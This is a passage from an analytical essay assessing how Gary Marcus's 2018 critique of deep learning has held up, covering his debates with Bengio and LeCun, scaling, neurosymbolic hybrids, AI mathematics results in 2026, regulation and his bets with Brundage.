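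A good deal of evidence supports this objection. Marcus's own paper ends with a list of researchers who had recently pointed out similar limits, and it quotes Hinton as "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, which he had helped pioneer. Synced recalled that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had agreed in October 2017 that deep learning research was no longer on the fast track. Some of the criticism was much older than deep learning's success. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens Marcus's review to one the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote decades earlier, in the first round of the argument.

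Marcus answered that the field's leaders admitted there were limits but rarely said what they were. In his Nautilus essay he complained that the 2015 *Nature* article said almost nothing about them. The complaint is a little harsh, because the article ends by saying that major progress will come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning, which implies that something was missing.

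He also cited Andrew Ng, who had led AI groups at Google and Baidu. Ng wrote in 2016 that if a typical person could do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it now or in the near future. The essay leaves out Ng's "probably", but the claim was very bold even with it. Marcus had written the paper partly for readers with less technical background, who were more likely to have heard claims like Ng's than specialists' private doubts.

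At least one researcher thought specialists needed the message too. In a paper-length discussion of Marcus's ideas, Tsimenidis (2020) tried to clear up "metaphysical misconceptions" that he believed many researchers held and that might misdirect them. He also worried that short-term benefits from applications would hamper long-term progress. Marcus had similarly feared that the field would keep refining one accessible class of models and neglect riskier ideas. This fear now looks exaggerated, because most of the ten limitations eased even though the field kept concentrating on deep learning.

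In November 2018 Dietterich said, as Marcus reports it, that nobody had proved any limit on what deep learning could do and that the technique was still evolving. Marcus called this "technically correct" but thought there was strong evidence of limits, including weak reasoning, poor language comprehension and adversarial examples. He also cited a new study in which Michael Alcorn, Anh Nguyen and others tested networks on familiar objects in unusual positions. One network mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. LeCun compared the images to Picasso paintings, and Marcus objected that some of the images were ordinary photographs.

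A proof of the kind Dietterich had in mind would be hard to find. As Marcus notes, a deep network can in principle represent any finite mapping, so a proof would have to show a limit on what networks can learn from a realistic amount of data. Researchers have since proved some limits of this kind. Boix-Adserà and colleagues, for example, proved that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols. But each proof applies to a particular design, and engineers can switch to another. Marcus's evidence had a similar weakness, because it showed only what existing systems couldn't do, and much of it is now out of date.

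### The dispute over Bengio's interview

Dietterich made that point during a larger quarrel, which began with an interview Yoshua Bengio gave to *MIT Technology Review* in November 2018. Bengio said researchers should not be satisfied with "short-term, incremental advances". He wanted to extend deep learning to reasoning, learning about causes and exploring the world to gain information.

Marcus tweeted the interview approvingly. He thought Bengio had changed his view, or at least his emphasis, in the direction Marcus had long recommended. In a 2012 *New Yorker* article, Marcus had written that deep learning lacked ways to represent causes and had no obvious way to perform logical inferences. He wrote in *Nautilus* that Bengio was now "pretty much saying the same thing".

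LeCun's response was hostile. By Marcus's account, LeCun said that Marcus hated deep learning, that he had no right to criticise it because he didn't develop algorithms, and that he had recognised its value only in the past few days. Marcus replied that he had used deep learning at his own company and had written in January that nobody needed to abandon it. In a February 2019 interview with Synced, *AI Hasn't Found Its Isaac Newton*, he accused LeCun of attacking his credentials because LeCun lacked a good argument.

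LeCun made a more reasonable version of the complaint on Twitter. He challenged Marcus to stop "making a career" of criticising deep learning without proposing practical alternatives. He then granted that a critic doesn't need an alternative, but said that nobody should get credit for a solution they haven't proposed.

This was a fair point about Marcus's remedy. The best example in the Nautilus essay is a system by Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette at DeepMind that combined gradient descent with explicit variables. It learned fizz-buzz, a counting game in which players replace multiples of three and five with words. A standard multilayer network could not learn the game, but fizz-buzz is a very small problem. When Synced asked Marcus for examples of the combination he had in mind, he said, "I don't think that what I want exists in AI yet."

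Marcus was also only partly right about Bengio. The two agreed on what was missing, but Bengio had not mentioned adding symbols in the quoted passage. Bengio had told the writer Martin Ford the same year that the brain "is all neural networks", and that researchers needed new designs and training methods that could do what classical AI had attempted.

### The Bengio–Marcus debate

Bengio set out his plan in a keynote at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) on 11 December 2019. According to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), he conceded much of what Marcus had said, including that deep learning systems learned narrowly, needed more data than people, made "stupid mistakes" and coped badly when conditions changed. He did not expect larger networks and data sets to fix these problems. Borrowing terms from psychology, he said that deep learning was good at "system 1" thinking, which is fast and intuitive,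 and now had to learn "system 2" thinking, the slow and deliberate kind that people use to plan or write a program.

He wanted to get there by changing the networks. Attention, for example, could work with pairs of names and values, somewhat like the variables in a program. Networks could also learn about causes from how their data changed over time. Engineers usually destroy that information by shuffling the examples. He rejected a return to symbolic AI because people have to write its rules by hand and it handles uncertainty poorly. When someone in the audience called his plan a hybrid, he said it wasn't one.

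Twelve days later, Bengio and Marcus debated for two hours at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, a review of the year's quarrel, calls the conversation "remarkably civil". Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reports that they found common ground on hybrid systems but differed over terminology and the history of the methods. In 2022, Marcus described less agreement, writing in Noema that Bengio had "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation".

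These accounts are compatible if Marcus and Bengio meant different things by "hybrid". Bengio wanted networks to do some of what symbolic programs do, and according to Marcus, he talked during the debate about passing variables by name, a technique from older programming languages. But he rejected adding a rule-based system to a network.

Marcus and Bengio exchanged five written replies over the next ten days, much of them about what "deep learning" means. Marcus titled one of his *A research program is not a set of techniques*, and Bengio answered it with a definition of the term. Marcus told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that Bengio required only that deep learning be "neurologically based". A definition that broad could cover a network with variables inside it, which is much of what Marcus was asking for.

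Bengio and Marcus also made bets about what would happen, which Marcus quotes in *The Next Decade in AI*. Bengio bet that variants of deep learning could achieve "symbolic-like computation" by very different means from classical AI. They would avoid classical AI's slow search through possibilities, but they would have limits like those of people, who can follow only a few levels of nesting. Marcus bet that any robust system would have some mechanism for attaching values to variables (variable binding), as in setting *x* to 5, and for then operating on those variables.

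Marcus recognised that both bets could come true. He wrote that someone could unknowingly build a neural network that manipulates symbols, and that the way to find out was to check whether its parts correspond to variables, bindings and operations. If they did, he would count it as a victory for both neural networks and symbol manipulation.

The practical disagreement was over whether people must build such machinery in or whether a suitable network can learn it. In *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through*, a Communications of the ACM article written a decade after the breakthrough of 2012, Bengio and LeCun still saw no reason why deep learning systems could not learn to reason. LLMs have since largely confirmed their view, because transformers learned to reason without anyone writing rules of inference into them, although many also run ordinary code as a tool. Marcus's bet is harder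 to settle. Attention can match positions regardless of which symbols they hold, which looks like part of what variable binding requires, but researchers would have to trace how a large model uses attention to know whether it meets all the requirements.

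## How did the paper shape Marcus's later criticism?

Much of what Marcus has written about AI since 2018 defends three claims from the paper: that deep learning might be approaching a wall, that engineers should combine it with symbol manipulation, and that hype and unreliable systems do harm. Deep learning didn't hit a wall in any ordinary sense, though Marcus was right that bigger models alone would not be enough. Hybrid systems are now common, but most combine the two approaches more loosely than the ones he pointed to in 2018. His warnings about harm changed the most, from a worry about the future of AI research to a case for regulating companies.

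### The wall

The 2018 paper mentions a wall only in a heading and one sentence. Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and that Hinton and the Google engineer François Chollet had begun to imply as much, but he didn't say what would count as hitting it. At the top of the paper, he quoted Chollet's remark that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory". Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in 2022, which can only be true of its use for LLMs.

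The hedge was gone from the title of his March 2022 essay, Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). The target was new too. The 2018 paper was mostly about networks trained on labels or scores, while the essay attacked scaling, the idea that LLMs would keep improving as developers made them larger. That idea drew on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, depends on its number of parameters *N* roughly like this:

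loss = constant / *N*^0.076

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the remaining loss by about 16%, so returns diminish. It can't be used to predict how much a given cut in loss will improve a model's reasoning.

Marcus pressed that last point, arguing that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. He said the scaling "laws" were only observations and might stop holding, and he cited reports from DeepMind and Google that larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. He and Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus also described a contest to play NetHack, a game whose dungeon is different every time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries three to one.

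Many of the replies were jokes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", and LeCun wrote that cars with AI driving aids weren't hitting walls either. LeCun gave a more serious answer in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, written with Jacob Browning, a philosopher in his lab. They pointed out that critics had said before that neural networks had hit a wall. The networks of the 1960s could not compute some simple functions, later ones were hard to train, and after that there was too little data or too little of it had labels. Researchers got past each problem, and Browning and LeCun expected them to do the same with symbolic reasoning, which LLMs could already do, though unreliably. But they agreed that scaling alone would not produce human-like intelligence.

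In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus replied that he had never said all progress would stop, only that deep learning by itself was the wrong tool for tasks such as reasoning. He called the argument from past successes weak, comparing it to assuming that a start-up's valuation will keep rising because it has risen so far. As evidence, he cited Minerva, a leading system of the time, which struggled to multiply four-digit numbers and scored 50% on a hard high-school maths exam.

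On the essay's second anniversary, Marcus went through it point by point in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and marked most of it "still true". He would only have softened the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all. Some of the claims were vague enough to make that verdict easy. For example, he had written that deep learning systems "frequently succumb to stupid errors", without giving an error rate that a later system could beat. That July, Marcus (2024) forecast more boldly in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI would "soon flame out", but it did not.

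By February 2025, Marcus was making a narrower claim, that pure scaling had failed (Marcus, 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*). Elon Musk's company had trained Grok 3 with 15 times the computing power of Grok 2, yet Grok 3 still produced a report of an earthquake in Montana that never happened. Developers had begun to let models reason for longer before answering, and Marcus granted that this would help for a while. He expected it to work best in maths and programming, where developers can produce large amounts of verified training data.

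This version has held up better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, though he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But if better algorithms contributed that much, deep learning had more room to improve than the word "wall" suggests. Four years after Minerva's 50%, AI systems are settling famous open problems in mathematics. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose steeply within months. Marcus answers that the systems behind such results are no longer pure deep learning.

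### What counts as a hybrid?

In the 2018 paper, Marcus began his case for symbols with equations such as *f* = *ma*, which gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including untried values. Symbolic programs have this generality but are often brittle, while deep learning is good at perception, so he proposed integrating the two. Most of the early steps he listed put symbolic operations inside a network or trained the network together with them. One system answered questions about tables by learning which of several built-in operations to apply. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-authored that work. Marcus wrote that more work on integrating "microprocessor-like operations into neural networks" could be extremely valuable.

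In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus made the proposal more specific. Symbol manipulation needs variables, values bound to them, and operations such as addition that work for every value without learning. The first of his four steps was to combine this machinery with deep learning. The others were to build a large store of knowledge, some of it abstract and causal, to enable systems to reason with it, and to give them internal models of the world that they update as things change.

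Marcus also counted systems as hybrids if networks and symbols work side by side in them. Google Search uses neural language models together with a database of facts, and DeepMind's AlphaGo uses networks to judge positions in Go and a symbolic search to explore possible moves. This standard is looser than most of his 2018 examples suggest, but he adopted it years before LLMs were running code, so he didn't invent it to take credit for them. It does let him use similar work as evidence for both sides of his argument. In 2018 he gave DeepMind's board-game systems as an example of how much data deep learning needs, and in 2022 he gave AlphaGo as an example of a successful hybrid.

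The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows the difference between calling a symbolic tool and having symbolic operations built in. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. As Marcus recounts in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Apple researchers found in 2025 that LLMs could solve the puzzle with a few disks but broke down with more. A program of a few lines solves it for any number of disks. An LLM that writes and runs this program will get the right answer, but the variables and rules are in the program. The network only identifies that a program would help, writes it and reads the result. If the same operations were built into the network, it could apply them in its own reasoning without calling a program.

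In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count LLMs that use code interpreters as neurosymbolic. In a footnote, they call it "a nuanced point of debate" whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver, but they don't resolve the question, even though much of Marcus's claim to have been vindicated depends on the answer.

Marcus makes that claim most strongly about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to leaked source code whose 3,167-line core has 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He likens it to the classical AI of John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

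This doesn't follow from the code. Nearly all software contains if-then rules, and a reader pointed out beneath the post that OpenAI had used simple string matching to screen even GPT-3's output. By that standard GPT-3 was a hybrid too, yet it was one of Marcus's main examples of deep learning's failings in 2022. The software around a model matters, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, but it can't make a good programming agent out of a model that can't program. Belle and Marcus themselves say LLMs did not seem to reliably understand how to use their tools.

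In a 2026 post on X that traeai reproduces, Marcus says he wrote "completely explicitly", in 2018 and again in 2022, that deep learning would need neurosymbolic AI as a supplement. He cites tool use and code interpreters as part of the evidence that he was right. The 2018 paper does recommend combining networks with symbols, so the general claim is fair. But it never describes a network that writes and runs ordinary code, and most of its examples are closer to building symbolic operations into the system itself. Its main criticism was that networks themselves extrapolate badly, a problem that tools can work around without fixing.

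Critics of the remedy mostly object to having people build in the symbols. Browning and LeCun note that researchers had worked on hybrids since the 1980s, often with worse results than plain networks, and argue that networks can learn to manipulate symbols from examples. Marcus answers that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds that general methods backed by computing power beat human knowledge in the long run. Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Tool use largely avoids this objection, because the model writes its own programs and nobody has to put the rules into the network.

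### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained the next day that the company had said almost nothing about how it got them. It hadn't described the model's design, training or failure rate, or said whether the model wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean, the proof checker. Marcus thought the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or might just be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that wouldn't help outside mathematics. His complaint was reasonable because, although the proofs are correct either way, outsiders need those details to judge how far the method would carry over to other fields.

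On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that, with the help of Anthropic's Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave several reasons not to draw broad conclusions from it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought that current AI could not have done it alone. The proof ran to 250,000 pages and, as far as he had heard, introduced no new techniques. It also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formalised mathematics that has no equivalent in medicine or business. He compared the result to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which didn't lead to much outside chess.

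The reliance on Lean is good evidence for some kind of hybrid. Nobody could check 250,000 pages by hand, and Lean provides a certainty that no LLM can. But Lean mainly checks proofs. It can fill in routine steps, but it doesn't devise a strategy for proving the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge and Claude deserve the credit for that. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model. Marcus has a stronger case when he says that progress is easier where a computer can check the answer, which he had also predicted in 2024.

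His point about human guidance was true of the Riemann hypothesis but not of every result. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind in an infinite-dimensional space must likewise keep some smaller part of the space within itself. The paper gives a counterexample, so the answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. A formal version then passed computer proof checkers.

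Marcus's objection to the length of the Riemann proof doesn't apply here either, since this proof is five pages long and mathematicians can read it themselves. Symbolic software still helped confirm the result, and it may have helped train the model. The work is therefore a hybrid by Marcus's 2020 standard, because a network found the proof and a symbolic program checked it. The use of that software isn't evidence that the network itself has symbolic operations built in.

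### From hype to regulation

In 2018 Marcus worried mainly that hype could hurt AI research by bringing on another "AI winter". Funding had collapsed in the 1970s after the Lighthill report, a British review, found AI too brittle and narrow to be useful. He pointed to Facebook's M, which the company had launched as a general-purpose assistant and then cut back to a few tasks such as calendar entries. He warned that driverless cars might disappoint investors next, but no AI winter has followed. The paper also mentions harm to the public, such as bias, but doesn't call for regulation.

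As LLMs spread, Marcus paid more attention to harm to the public. In his Nautilus essay he described a test of GPT-3 as a possible counsellor, in which it encouraged a user who talked about suicide. He also reported that a chatbot built on GPT-3 had spread falsehoods about Covid vaccines. If such errors come from how the systems work, and companies release the systems anyway, it makes sense for somebody else to check them first. In 2023 Marcus testified alongside Altman before a US Senate committee and called for safety reviews before wide release, like those for new drugs. His book *Taming Silicon Valley* followed in 2024.

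The obvious objection to advance approval is that it would delay useful products and favour companies that can afford the process. Marcus's examples show that unreliable systems can do harm, but not that a review would have caught the problem. Still, his case for approval doesn't depend on deep learning hitting a wall, because more people rely on a capable system, so its mistakes can do more damage. Marcus also worries that rapid progress could outpace work on aligning AI with human values. In his November 2026 post he still held that AI was not trustworthy enough for many uses.

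### Challenges, bets and predictions

The 2018 paper proposes four challenges that would push AI beyond what it can learn from labelled data. Current systems clearly meet one of them, scientific reasoning at the level of an American eighth-grade exam. Another is to watch any video, read any text or listen to any podcast, and then answer open-ended questions about it, such as what the characters want. LLMs do this well with text, but their performance on video is harder to judge.

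For the games challenge, Marcus wanted practice at one game to improve play at a very different one. GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but that benchmark doesn't measure whether one game helped with the next. The remaining challenge is a robot that can build things such as tents and IKEA shelves from instructions, without vast amounts of trial and error. This challenge is probably the furthest from being met, and progress in maths and games is little evidence of progress on it.

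Marcus has also offered to bet on his views. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over the future of AI. In December 2024 Marcus made a smaller bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they wrote together, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

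Seven of the tasks are:

- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", all with little or no human involvement. A panel of judges will decide, and may allow about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task.

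The bet remains open. Looking back on 2025, Marcus counted at most four tasks as solved, and perhaps none. Brundage's chances have improved since then, at least on games and formal proofs. But the seven tasks in the list are not enough for him to win, so he needs at least one of the other three. Discovery looks the most likely, because an AI model itself found the invariant subspace counterexample. The judges would have to accept mathematics as science and the result as paradigm-shifting. If they did, a kind of achievement that Marcus considers narrow could help Brundage win.

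Marcus's predictions for 2026 have had mixed results. He said there would be no artificial general intelligence in 2026 or 2027, and he still sees none, though there is no agreed test. He was right that a backlash would grow and that AI would be an issue in the midterm elections. Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) that local voters had overwhelmingly sided against new data centres. He also predicted that 2025 would be remembered as the peak of the bubble, though he allowed that valuations might rise further first. AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, but The Next Web reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq had set a record the month before. By his own count, sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct, and he expected to do worse in 2026 because the field had become more open to new ideas.
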